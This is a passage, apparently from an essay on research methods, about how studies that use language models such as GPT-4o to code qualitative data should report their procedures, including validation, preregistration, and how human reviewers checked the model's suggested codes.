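Recent papers recommend that researchers report more than that a person checked the results. Nakamura and colleagues want researchers to publish their codebook and report agreement among models, among people or between the two, calculated on a random subset. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the choice of model, prompt and settings in advance and reporting every combination tried. Their reason is that a researcher choosing among a few models and prompts could have made an effect look significant in 94% of the cases where none existed. Song and colleagues advise authors who correct their estimates to state their assumptions and compare the corrected estimates with those from human codes alone. Because these recommendations come from research papers, authors can ignore them unless a journal adopts them.

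The ultrasound study is an example of fairly detailed disclosure. It followed COREQ, a 2007 checklist for reporting interviews and focus groups. The checklist covers how many people coded the data and what software they used, but it predates language models. Bashir and colleagues also name the model, print the prompt, identify who checked the codes, and list the reasons for discarding a code, such as a lack of support in the transcript.

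They do not report how many codes GPT-4o suggested or how many the reviewers discarded. Those numbers would only give an edit rate. To judge the review, a reader would also need to know whether the reviewers had coded any passages before seeing GPT-4o's suggestions, how many known errors they caught, and how many correct codes they wrongly changed.
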